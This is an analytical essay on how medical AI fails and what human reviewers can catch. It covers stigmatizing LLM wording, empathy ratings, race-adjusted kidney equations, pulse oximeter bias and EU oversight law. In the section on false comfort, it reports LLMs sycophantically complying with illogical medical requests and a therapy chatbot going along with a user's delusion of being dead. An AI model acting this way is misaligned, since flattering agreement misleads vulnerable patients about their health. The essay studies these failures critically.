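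Stigmatizing language appeared in 35.4% of the answers, according to Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language*. When the researchers added instructions about wording to the prompts, the figure fell to 6.3%. The 88% reduction in likelihood given in the announcement is the drop in the odds; the share of answers fell by 82%. Longer answers were more likely to contain a stigmatizing term.

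The 35.4% includes some fairly mild wording. The list of terms to avoid has "junkie" on it, but also "habit", and "clean" for a negative drug test. Physicians decided what counted, and the researchers want patients and families to help refine the definitions.

*Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a 2026 review, reports that the LLMs used these labels most when the prompt already contained them. A patient who writes "I'm an addict" may therefore see the word "addict" repeated in the reply. The review also describes a study by Hackl in which LLMs often used person-first language for depression and anxiety but did so much less reliably for addiction.

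LLMs learn from what people write, and clinicians write this way too. *Stigmatizing Language for Alcohol Use Disorder and Liver Disease* examined the websites of US liver transplant centers. Of the 82 that discussed alcohol use or the liver diseases it causes, 72 used stigmatizing terms, as did 18 of 39 addiction psychiatry websites. These figures aren't comparable with the 35.4%, because a whole website is more likely to include a stigmatizing term than a single answer is. But they suggest that a liver specialist would probably not notice "alcoholic" in a draft, since the word is likely to be on the department's own website.

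Stigmatizing language can affect a patient's care. People who use drugs sometimes delay going to a hospital, play down their pain or hide their drug use because they expect contempt, according to *There's a lot of people who love them*, a 2025 study of the words clinicians and patients use. Health professionals also judged patients more harshly after reading stigmatizing language, in research cited by *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes*. LLMs seem to have the same problem. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) reports that stigmatizing language in clinical notes skews their decisions, so an unkind word in one note can contribute to an error in the next output.

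For mental illness, the most detailed test is by Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*. They wrote 72 descriptions of fictional people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday troubles, varying the person's gender, race and education. Using 14 questions from a long-running survey of the American public, they asked several LLMs about each person, including whether the LLM would be willing to work closely with the person and whether the person was likely to be violent.

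The researchers gave the models a prompt that described good therapy and told them not to stigmatize. GPT-4o still gave a stigmatizing answer to 38% of the questions that measured stigma, and Llama 3.1 405B to 75%. None of the models stigmatized the people with everyday troubles, but every model answered every time that it was unwilling to have the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family.

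This result is hard to interpret because an LLM has no family for anyone to marry into. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that answers to survey questions may not predict how a model behaves in conversation. The models are also old now. The Mass General Brigham study is better evidence of what patients might read, since it examined the wording of answers to clinical questions.

### Bad news with nobody there

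Hospitals often post results to the patient portal as soon as they are ready, so a patient may read them before a doctor calls. In the past, the patient might not have understood much of a pathology report, but an LLM can now translate it into plain language.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 simplified pathology reports. Patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10, and consultations took 70% less time. Most people benefit from this, but a patient who opens the simplified report at home understands at once that she has cancer, with nobody there to tell her how treatable it is. The shorter consultation may also leave less time to comfort her, depending on how the doctor uses the time saved.

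Holding every bad result until an appointment isn't obviously kinder, because some patients would much rather know on Friday than spend the weekend wondering. When a hospital orders a test, it could ask patients how they want to hear the result.

A reviewer can do little about timing, because the draft doesn't show when the patient will open it or who will be with them. Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop* argues that lawmakers should ask whether a worried patient has a reliable way to reach a person. A phone number that someone answers on a Friday night would probably help the man with cirrhosis more than a second doctor checking the message.

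### The indignity of being judged by a machine

The man might object that a machine's decision treats him as an object, even if the risk score was accurate and someone explained it gently. This is called the dignitary complaint. Crootof and colleagues note that some Europeans consider a human decision-maker a fundamental right, and they connect this idea with the chance to answer back. If the clinic ranks the man by his records alone, he can't tell anyone that he stopped drinking in March, and the clinic will keep judging him by his past drinking.

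The strong form of the argument requires only a human's presence, so a doctor could satisfy it by approving a patient's place on the list. The weak form would also require her to listen to what happened in March or tell him how to appeal.

Zarsky considers the strong form "anachronistic" and suggests protecting dignity in another way, by assuring people that the process is precise, effective and free of discrimination. A patient could then feel respected because the system was built to get his case right.

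The strong form is particularly hard to defend for patients who have had bad experiences with people. Someone who avoids hospitals because the staff treat drug users with contempt may find a human decision more demeaning than a score. The weak form is easier to defend, because it calls for a person who listens. But Crootof and colleagues warn that the person may rubber-stamp the result, and that dignity sometimes has to give way to other values. For example, many patients would choose the machine if human review added six weeks to the wait for a scan.

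Still, plenty of patients feel something like the strong view. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one in four Americans is comfortable with a doctor using AI. But a November survey found that most Americans are comfortable with AI having input on their care as long as human oversight remains (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*). The promise of oversight may explain much of the difference. Young people in the focus groups of *Children and adolescents' views on artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare* likewise wanted doctors to use AI for support but make the decisions themselves.

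Some of this discomfort may be about accuracy. The 2026 paper *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes a theory that people resist medical AI partly because they believe algorithms neglect what is unique about them. Better evidence could in principle relieve this worry about poor fit. Some of the discomfort may be about data. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study of legal decisions in which people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, but cared far more about whether the data had been gathered for that decision or came from a third party.

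### Readers usually find AI text warmer

If coldness were a special weakness of machines, people who didn't know the author should prefer clinicians' messages. They mostly don't.

In the best-known study, from 2023, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 195 questions that doctors had answered on AskDocs, a Reddit forum. Three clinicians rated the answers without knowing who had written them, and judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers writing to strangers, so the 4.6% is a poor guide to how doctors write to their own patients.

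Many similar studies followed. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 of them, all from 2023 and 2024, in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*. In 13, raters found at least one chatbot significantly more empathetic than the human professionals. When the reviewers pooled the 13 studies with usable figures (not quite the same 13), ChatGPT's average empathy rating was 0.87 standard deviations higher than the professionals' (confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or about two points higher on a ten-point scale. With that difference, a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply has about a 73% chance of seeming more empathetic than a randomly chosen human one.

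Richter and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, with AI ahead on empathy in five of six direct comparisons. Their review includes some of the same studies, among them the one by Ayers and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The evidence has serious gaps. All the comparisons that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed were of written text, so the clinicians couldn't show empathy by nodding, pausing or leaning forward. None of the raters were the patients who had asked the questions. Fourteen of the 15 studies used an unvalidated measure of empathy, often a single question. Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* that researchers in this field use the word "empathy" inconsistently.

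Only two of the 15 studies had clinicians replying to their own patients with the records in front of them, which is how a hospital would use AI drafts. In one, GPT-4 was ahead by 0.48 standard deviations, but in the other, dermatologists were ahead of GPT-3.5 by 0.99. The AI advantage is therefore much less certain in the setting that matters most here.

Clinicians may also seem cold because they are in a hurry. In one study of questions about breast reconstruction, full-length ChatGPT answers seemed warmer than those of the surgical team, but brief ones weren't significantly different. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, a 2024 study, found that readers' satisfaction was associated with the length of clinicians' replies but not with the length of AI replies.

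In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) compared the wording of doctors' and ChatGPT's answers. Research assistants who did not know AI was involved coded 65 pairs of answers from the AskDocs study. ChatGPT's answers did more to acknowledge the patient's feelings, reassure and avoid judgment. The largest difference was in how rushed the writer seemed, with doctors averaging 2.42 on a three-point scale and ChatGPT 1.11.

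These results are compatible with the findings on stigma, because a long, sympathetic message to the man with cirrhosis can still call him an alcoholic. Greater length seems to make a message feel warmer to most readers while giving the LLM more chances to use a hurtful word. An average empathy rating could easily fail to reflect a word that bothers only the patients it describes.

### What changes when patients know

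In almost all of these studies, the raters didn't know which answers came from AI. Ruben and colleagues tested how much this matters. They asked 1,454 American adults to imagine being the patient and rate one answer, which came with a statement, either true or false, about who wrote it. The table shows the average empathy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What participants believed | ChatGPT wrote the answer | A physician wrote the answer |
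|---|---|---|
| A physician wrote it | 3.65 | 2.58 |
| A chatbot wrote it | 3.30 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's text was worth about one point, whatever people believed. Believing that a physician had written the answer was worth about 0.3.

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with the patient advisory committee of Duke University's health system. The 1,455 members who responded read hypothetical exchanges about a prescription refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan. Either a physician or GPT-3.5 had written the reply. Some replies ended with a note attributing them to a human or to AI, again sometimes falsely, and others did not name an author.

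People rated the AI replies higher by 0.30 points out of 5 for satisfaction and 0.43 for how cared for they felt. A note naming AI as the author reduced satisfaction by 0.13 compared with a note naming a human. Omitting the note had about the same effect as naming a human, which suggests that people assume a human author. Disclosure did not have a significantly different effect for serious news, although the researchers had expected it to matter more there. However, the respondents were volunteers, older and better educated than the members who didn't reply, and none were waiting for a real scan result.

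Disclosing AI involvement may have a greater downside when someone needs comfort. Howcroft and colleagues mention a study of online emotional-support chats in which people rated AI-assisted replies as more empathetic than human ones until they learned that AI was involved.

Patients also judge doctors for using AI. Reis, Choi and colleagues showed 1,030 American adults advertisements for fictitious family doctors (*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, October 2026). Some advertisements said the practice used AI tools for diagnostics and therapy, and others said it never did. Participants thought the doctors who used AI were less warm and less competent. They were also less willing to book an appointment with these doctors and more likely to want a second opinion. The penalty was larger among people under 45, though the researchers hadn't planned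 that analysis.

The effects were modest, with AI use accounting for roughly 4% of the variation in warmth and 7% in willingness to book. A doctor who advertises that she never uses AI may also seem unusually devoted, which would exaggerate the gap. Reis and colleagues note that real patients know more about their doctor than they could learn from one advertisement. Their study concerned diagnosis and treatment, so it provides little evidence of how patients react to a doctor who uses AI to draft a message.

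One possible explanation is that patients see AI use as a lack of effort. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 135 adults discussed their stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor who consulted an AI system. Participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI agreed with it, and thought the doctor was lazier when the AI disagreed.

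A hospital could avoid the penalty by not disclosing its use of AI, at least where no law requires disclosure. Cavalier and colleagues argue against this because patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and because hiding it would add to clinicians' existing power over patients. The penalty in the Duke figures was fairly small. With the AI note, 78% of respondents were satisfied, compared with 82% for the human note. The most popular wording was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools."

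### Whether warmth needs a person behind it

People disagree about whether a warm message from software is kind. If kindness depends on how words affect the patient, the ratings suggest that LLMs are often good at it. But many people think being kind involves caring about someone, and on that view such a message can only imitate kindness.

Moore and colleagues take the second view of therapy, arguing that the relationship between therapist and client requires human characteristics such as an identity and a stake in the outcome. A therapist who hurts a client may lose the client's trust and perhaps a license, whereas a chatbot has nothing to lose. They also cite interviews in which people valued a chatbot's unconditional acceptance but found it almost addictive.

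For most medical messages, this is probably too demanding. A hospital's first duty is to avoid hurting patients needlessly, and it can do that with well-chosen words even if nobody feels anything. Few people want their doctor to be moved by a refill request. But if the message to the man with cirrhosis includes "I'm so sorry", he will reasonably assume that somebody feels sorry.

Ruben and colleagues got their highest empathy ratings, 3.65, from people who wrongly believed a physician had written ChatGPT's words. A doctor can bring that belief much closer to the truth by reading the draft, deciding it says what she wants to say to this patient, and sending it. Human review can add this even when she changes nothing, but only if she has really read the message.

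### Pleasant and false

A message can also be too comforting. Suppose a woman writes that she has found a lump in her breast, and the AI drafts a reply saying that lumps are very common and hers is nothing to worry about. She feels better and doesn't come in. The message is gentle, but it is an error because nobody has examined the lump. Changing the tone wouldn't fix it, since the harm comes from her believing the reassurance.

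LLMs are prone to this because they tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes a study in which LLMs overwhelmingly complied with illogical medical requests, even though they had the information needed to object.

Moore and colleagues found a disturbing form of unkindness when they gave LLMs and therapy chatbots a message from someone puzzled that everyone acted normally "when I know I'm actually dead". This is a known delusion, and a good reply would gently make clear that the person is alive. None of the LLMs did so, though all invited the person to say more. Noni, a chatbot on the therapy platform 7 Cups, sympathized with the difficult feelings that can follow "after passing away".

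Across all the mental health prompts, 16 human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, while every LLM scored below 80%. The commercial chatbots scored about 50%, though each answered only ten prompts. Newer models may do better.

Empathy ratings are a poor way to detect false comfort. Participants in the study by Ruben and colleagues rated ChatGPT's answers higher for quality, trust and empathy, but they were members of the public, and most couldn't have checked whether the answers were medically correct. A hospital that chose its drafting tool by patient satisfaction might end up with one that reassures people too much. Reviewers therefore have to check reassurances as strictly as they check doses.

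### Whether reviewers make drafts kinder

The Mass General Brigham researchers advise clinicians to proofread LLM text for stigmatizing language before using it with patients. Clinicians who know what to look for can replace a word like "alcoholic", but it is less clear whether their edits as a whole make a message kinder.

AI replies can stay warm after human review. The Duke physicians checked the AI replies for accuracy and made minimal changes, and readers still felt more cared for. Howcroft and colleagues' review also includes a randomized trial at a hospital reception in China, in which nurses worked either alone or with a GPT-3.5 system whose replies a human supervised. Raters found the supervised system more empathetic by 0.79 standard deviations. But neither study shows whether the human changes made the text warmer or colder.

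A doctor who edits the draft could plausibly make it kinder or less kind. She might add that she remembers how worried the man's wife was. Or, with only two minutes, she might cut the draft to three lines and lose the sentences that acknowledged his fear. The coding by Ruben and colleagues gives some reason to expect less kind edits, since the doctors' own answers were more rushed and contained more orders.

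A hospital could test whether review makes messages kinder by keeping each draft along with the message the doctor sent. Patients could rate both without knowing which was which, and someone could count the stigmatizing terms in each. Yesil recommends a similar comparison for factual mistakes. Software could help with the counting. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, a small LLM trained for the task classified intensive care notes with 97.2% accuracy and found some stigmatizing notes that the human annotators had missed.

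Howcroft and colleagues suggest reversing the roles, so that the clinician writes the reply and the AI improves its tone. This would use the AI for what it appears to do well, based on the ratings, while the medical content would come from someone who knows the patient. The clinician would still have to read the result, because softening a sentence can change its meaning, for example from "you need a biopsy this week" to "you may wish to consider a biopsy".

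Price told Michigan Law that explaining results kindly and checking them are separate jobs. For the man with cirrhosis, different people could do them at different times. A liver specialist who has never met him can check the diagnosis against his blood tests and scans before the message goes out. After he reads it, he needs someone to sit with him or stay on the phone while he asks whether he is going to die. A nurse who couldn't have interpreted the scan might do that very well.

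## How the four failures differ in kind

A message to the man with cirrhosis can be accurate and still cruel, so checking the diagnosis and comforting him take different skills. The table compares the four failures on five questions.

| Question | Error | Bias | Poor fit | Unkindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By what standard is the output wrong? | The facts and ordinary medical practice | Equal treatment of groups, on some chosen measure | This patient's circumstances and goals | Whether it needlessly hurts or demeans the patient |
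| Can it exist in a single output? | Yes | Rarely; it is usually a pattern | Yes | Yes |
| What must a reviewer know to see it? | Medicine and the patient's record | Results for many patients, by group | Facts or wishes the algorithm did not use | How this patient will take it, and when it will arrive |
| Would a more accurate algorithm remove it? | Yes | Sometimes | Yes for missing facts, no for values | Rarely |
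| Who can put it right? | The reviewer in one case, the developer in all | The developer, or the hospital that chooses the tool and its threshold | The reviewer together with the patient | Whoever chooses the words and the timing |

Bias can occasionally show in a single output. If a formula openly adjusts for race, a doctor can see from one laboratory result that race changed the number, though she can't tell from it whether the change was fair.

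The knowledge a reviewer needs isn't always medical. A patient's daughter may notice a poor fit or an unkind sentence sooner than a specialist would, though she would probably miss a wrong dose.

Greater accuracy removes only some bias. A more accurate sepsis model may miss fewer cases in women. But a more accurate version of Optum's cost model would have ranked Black patients just as low, because it would have predicted the same unequal spending more precisely.

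Correcting one output doesn't change the algorithm, whether the problem was an error or bias. But a reviewer can often recognize an error on her own, while she usually needs an audit to know which biased outputs to change.

### The argument that all four are errors

Someone could object that the table makes one failure look like four. The argument would go like this:

1. An output is an error whenever the patient should have got a different one.
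2. A biased algorithm makes more of these errors for one group than for another.
3. Poor fit comes from a missing variable, and with that variable the algorithm would have given the right output.
4. An unkind output is a badly chosen one, since a kinder one was available.
5. So all four failures are errors, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would have none of them.

If this is right, a hospital can simply tell reviewers to check whether the output is correct, and it can expect each better model to need less checking.

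Premise 2 describes some bias well, since a sepsis score that misses sepsis more often in women makes more errors for women. But the number of errors and the gap between groups are separate quantities. A score that missed 15% of cases in both sexes would make more errors than one that missed 10% in men and 15% in women, but it would have no gap.

Crootof and colleagues note that even a statistically accurate conclusion can conflict with social values. Optum's algorithm seems to be an example, because it predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. But the hospital wanted to know who was sick, and the score underestimated how sick Black patients were, so a defender of premise 2 can reasonably argue that it was inaccurate for the hospital's purpose.

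That answer fails when the algorithm also has the right target. Suppose a transplant program ranks patients by how many years of life a new kidney would give them. A calibrated model predicts 12 years for patients who can afford the drugs they will need afterward and 8 years for those who can't. The predictions are correct and years of life are a sensible target, but the ranking puts poor patients last. Some people would call the ranking medically justified and others would call it biased, even if they agreed on every figure.

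Premise 3 is the most convincing of the four. The surgical risk score can give the Jehovah's Witness the right risk if it includes whether the patient accepts transfusions. A developer can also add a patient's values, such as how much she minds a month with severe side effects. But nobody can look that up in her record, and no later outcome will show what the number should have been. She may only work it out while talking to her doctor. The algorithm can use her answer, but her own judgment then makes the output right.

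Premise 4 is about whether an output was a good choice rather than whether it is true. More accurate test results would not have kept the word "alcoholic" out of the message to the man with cirrhosis. An LLM that better predicted his reaction might have avoided the word, but a more capable system would not help someone who objects to being judged by a machine at all. Crootof and colleagues point out that a regulator may want a human involved regardless of performance, or even if performance suffers. The weaker version of the dignity argument is closer to a concern about error, because a person who listens to the patient may learn something that also makes the decision more accurate.

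The argument depends mainly on premise 1, which stretches "error" to cover any output the patient shouldn't have got. All four failures are errors in that sense, but an accurate enough algorithm wouldn't necessarily remove them, because accuracy concerns only whether outputs are true. The reviewer would still have to look for four different things.

The argument holds for most missing facts and for much of the bias, which better data would reduce. Crootof and colleagues accept that every corrective role involves accuracy. They are right that accuracy isn't enough, because even with perfect predictions, people would still disagree about fairness, patients would still have different goals, and some true statements would still hurt people.

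### Kidney equations that adjusted for race

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. To measure GFR, a laboratory has to give the patient a marker substance and track how quickly the kidneys clear it. Doctors therefore usually estimate GFR from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood.

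A widely used 2009 equation, developed with data on more than 8,000 people from 10 studies, estimated GFR from creatinine, age, sex and race. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, it multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients because measured GFR was higher in Black participants than the other variables predicted.

In the US, patients with advanced kidney disease can start accruing waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls to about 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains. Suppose two patients have the same age, sex and creatinine, and the equation gives 18 for the one who isn't Black. It multiplies that result by 1.159 for the Black patient, giving 20.9, so he can't start accruing time until his kidneys get worse, while the other patient can start now.

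In 2021, Lesley Inker and colleagues tested the old equation and a new one without race against measured GFR. The old equation overestimated GFR by a median of 3.7 in Black participants and 0.5 in others, according to HealthDay's *Studies Evaluate Accuracy of eGFR Equations That Omit Race* (2021). The new equation underestimated GFR in Black participants and overestimated it in everyone else.

Whether this reduced bias depends on what one wants to make equal, and two reasonable definitions of "unbiased" again conflict. The new equation gives the same estimate to any two people with the same creatinine, age and sex. Inker and colleagues, in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, stress that race in these equations is a social category, not a biological one. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* objects that an estimate of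 75 used to correspond to about the same measured GFR in both groups and no longer does.

A task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that US laboratories adopt the new equation immediately. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that agreement with measured GFR was one of six considerations, which also included the consequences for care and "patient centeredness". The task force openly weighed accuracy against other values, much as Crootof and colleagues would expect.

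But a better measurement reduced the conflict. Cystatin C is a blood protein that, like creatinine, indicates how well the kidneys are filtering. According to the abstract of *New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR without race* (2021), race-free equations that used both cystatin C and creatinine were more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups than race-free equations that used only one. This supports the view that much bias comes from missing information.

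The old equation arguably had all four failures. Its results were systematically too high for Black patients, so many individual results were wrong and the results as a whole were biased. It could also fit a patient poorly, because someone with one Black parent got either the whole adjustment or none of it. And it could be unkind, because it is demeaning to learn that you would already be on the transplant list if the form gave a different race.

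A doctor at the bedside could see that the formula included race and that 20.9 was just above the cutoff. She couldn't tell whether 18 or 20.9 was more accurate, but she could order a cystatin C test or a direct measurement. She couldn't change the formula or restore the time the patient had lost.

The national transplant network required race-neutral estimates of kidney function for new registrations in 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to backdate the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old equation had held back, as HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* describes. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra time. HealthDay's *Wait-time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants in Black individuals* reports that the policy was associated with more transplants among Black patients.

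Even so, the correction missed many people. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* covered 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant center. Only 109 got waiting time back, an average of 2.7 years. Another 104 didn't have the old laboratory records needed to prove their case.

### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines two wavelengths of light through it. A simple algorithm uses the amount of light the blood absorbs to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin carrying oxygen. Researchers have reported for decades that the estimate tends to be too high in people with darker skin.

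Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five pulse oximeter models that England's National Health Service had given to covid patients to use at home. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients with arterial blood samples taken at the same time, and measured skin tone with a light sensor instead of relying on ethnicity. At the same true oxygen saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin.

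That matters because the home scheme told people to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. Among patients whose true saturation was 92% or less, the share of readings above 94% ranged, depending on the device model, from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin and from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin. False alarms were less common in patients with dark skin.

An invented example shows how a small shift can matter so much. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92%, and readings are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16% of readings will be above 94%. If the device reads 1 point too high, that share rises to 31%. For a healthier patient at 96%, the same shift cuts false alarms (readings below 94%) from 16% to 7%.

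The root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of the mistakes, rises only from 2.0 to 2.2 in this example. The international standard for pulse oximeters uses only that measure and requires tests on only ten people, with no rule about their skin tone. Martin and colleagues found no clear pattern in the root-mean-square error across skin tones, so a manufacturer could meet the standard without noticing the problem.

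Each missed case of low oxygen is an error, and the difference between the groups is bias. The readings are too high for patients with dark skin in general, so an audit by skin tone can find the problem, though it might look like poor fit because the device doesn't account for a fact about the patient. A device that was equally accurate at every skin tone would remove the bias, which makes this the best case for premise 2.

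A doctor can see the patient's skin and whether he is struggling to breathe. If she knows the research, she may distrust a reading of 95% and order an arterial blood test. A covid patient alone at home had less information for judging a reading. The doctor can't just subtract a point or two, because the size of the shift depends on the model and the patient's saturation. At high saturations all five devices read too low, so darker skin could make a reading more accurate. Martin and colleagues advise paying more attention to trends than to single readings, and considering the rest of the clinical picture.

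The bias can also affect other tools that use the readings. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of sleep tests. Scoring based on oxygen levels identified about 20% fewer of the breathing events visible in the airflow in Black participants than in White participants. A doctor who sees only the final severity score may not consider that the oximeter could have skewed it.

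Regulators could require better testing. Sleep Review's *Few manufacturers test pulse oximeters skin tone bias* reports that only 25% of the summaries for devices the FDA has cleared since 2016 contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin color. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance that recommends testing at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. Martin and colleagues warn that the draft would still accept a difference of 1.5 points, the top of the range they found. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the final version was only on the agency's second-tier list of priorities.

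### Less empathy for Black and Asian posters

People who ask for mental health support online rarely state their race, but an LLM can often guess it. For *Can AI Relate* (2024), Gabriel, Puri and colleagues collected 12,513 posts from mental health forums on Reddit and had GPT-4 infer the writers' race, age and gender. A researcher who checked 100 posts agreed with its race labels 94% of the time, including cases where the race was unclear.

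The team then compared replies to 253 posts that GPT-4 had labeled as written by Black people, 58 by Asian people, 47 by White people and 520 by people whose race it couldn't infer. Software trained on human ratings scored the empathy of each reply. Depending on the prompt and the comparison group, GPT-4's replies scored 2% to 15% lower for Black posters and 5% to 17% lower for Asian posters. (In the abstract, the upper figure for Black posters is 13%.) Scores did not differ in this way by age or gender.

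Human replies on the forums had a similar gap, with an average score of 0.447 for Black posters and 0.503 for White ones. Two clinical psychologists who rated replies to 50 posts without knowing who had written each reply still found GPT-4's more empathetic overall than those of human peers.

It is unclear how much of the gap was due to race itself. Gabriel and colleagues also took 11 posts that gave no clue to the writer's identity and added details such as "I am a 32yo Black woman". GPT-4's average empathy score changed little, from 0.53 for the original posts to between 0.47 and 0.55 for the altered versions. So the gap may partly reflect what people wrote about or how they wrote it. Eleven posts are too few to rule out a modest effect of race, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

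In a more recent experiment, *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025), non-White participants rated AI replies about trauma slightly higher for empathy than White participants did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment measured how readers perceived the replies, so it doesn't show whether a model writes less warmly to some people.

If the gap does reflect race, the failure is bias in how kind the replies are. This bias can exist even if no reply contains a false statement and perhaps even if no single reply is unkind. The scores in the experiment were around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2, so a 15% difference is less than a tenth of a point. A clinician who reviewed one reply to a Black poster would probably see a decent message, warmer than most people on the forum would have written.

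Premise 2 of the reduction treats bias as an unequal share of errors, so it can't explain this case. Bias seems to be an inequality in how an algorithm distributes anything that matters to patients, including kindness as well as accuracy.

### An accurate estimate of death that nobody asked for

Crootof and colleagues mention that some hospitals use software to predict whether patients are likely to die soon. Suppose such a model is well calibrated overall and for every group, and it gives a woman with advanced breast cancer a 70% chance of dying within six months. She has told her oncologist that she doesn't want to hear numbers. When she opens the patient portal to check the time of a scan, an AI-written summary of her case includes the 70%.

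The estimate is accurate, so this isn't an error, and there is no sign of bias. But it is a poor fit for her, although another patient with the same chart might want the number to decide whether to stop chemotherapy. It is also unkind, because it frightens her for no purpose she shares.

A more accurate model could make things worse. If better data led it to correctly raise her risk to 95%, the summary would be more informative but also more frightening. Although it is fair to call the disclosure a "badly chosen output", no improvement in the prediction would have led to a better choice.

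A reviewer would see the figure immediately, but recognizing the problem would depend on what she knew about the woman. A doctor covering for the oncologist might compare the 70% with the scans, find it plausible and approve the summary. The oncologist would know to take it out. She could also act on the estimate without mentioning it, by asking the woman soon how she wants to spend the coming months.

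### When one repair causes another failure

Reducing errors can increase bias. Crootof and colleagues note in passing that a more accurate system changes whom the remaining errors affect. Suppose an algorithm misses 50 sick patients in each of two equally large groups, and a new version misses 10 in the first group and 40 in the second. The total falls from 100 to 50 and both groups are better off, but the second group now has four times as many misses as the first.

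Removing bias can also cause errors. A laboratory could have responded to criticism of the kidney equations by keeping the 2009 formula and deleting its factor for Black patients. That version underestimated GFR in Black participants by an average of 12.3 in one study covered by *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*. Doctors use GFR to set the doses of some drugs, so an estimate that is too low may lead to a dose that is too small.

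Some researchers have suggested the opposite fix for pulse oximeters, which is to add race to the decision. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* describes a study in which a target reading of 92% reliably indicated enough oxygen in White patients, while Black patients needed a target of 95%. Separate targets would catch more low oxygen in Black patients, but some would get extra oxygen they didn't need. The targets would also share a weakness of the old kidney equations by using race as a stand-in for what matters. Pigment affects the light passing through a finger, and skin tone varies widely among people who call themselves Black. A device that measured skin tone and corrected for it would be easier to defend.

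Tailoring care to the patient can bring back unequal treatment. Suppose 100 English speakers and 100 patients who need an interpreter go home from the hospital with nobody to help them. Their risk scores don't account for help at home, so none gets a visit from a nurse. The hospital then tells doctors to ask patients whether they have help and to order a visit for anyone who has none. The doctors ask 80 of the English speakers but only 40 of the others, because arranging an interpreter takes time.

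The new policy sends a nurse to 120 people who need one, but it also creates a gap of 40 percentage points between groups that were treated alike before. Abandoning the policy would restore equality only by taking those visits away. It would be far better to put the question on the admission form, in every language the hospital's patients speak, so that patients are asked whether or not their doctor has time.

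LLMs raise a similar difficulty, because an instruction that makes a message more considerate could make the advice in it less fair. When Gabriel and colleagues told GPT-4 to take the poster's race, gender and age into account, the significant differences in empathy between racial groups disappeared, though the same approach had mixed results with other models. But Omar and colleagues found that LLMs given a patient's identity changed their medical recommendations without good reason. A hospital that wanted to try such an instruction would have to test both the empathy of the messages and the fairness of the advice, and might do better to give the LLM the patient's identity only after the medical content was settled.

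Kindness can also conflict with completeness. Leaving the 70% out of the woman's summary spares her a terrible evening. But if every message avoids the subject, she may agree to another round of chemotherapy without realizing how little time it is likely to give her. The omission would then be a dangerous error. Her oncologist can respect her wish not to hear numbers and still tell her, before she decides, that the treatment is unlikely to help for long.

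## Which failures the law asks a reviewer to catch

Laws and regulations differ on what human review of medical AI is for. Some reserve the final decision for a clinician. Others only require software makers to give clinicians what they need to check the output. One California law lets a hospital drop the warning label from an AI-generated message once somebody has read it.

### Europe's oversight rule

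Most requirements in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before it goes on sale. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider (the company that supplies the system) to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively.

When a radiologist works with an AI image reader, the provider must enable her to understand what the software can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and "remain aware" of automation bias. She must also be able to stop the software, and to disregard or reverse its output "in any particular situation".

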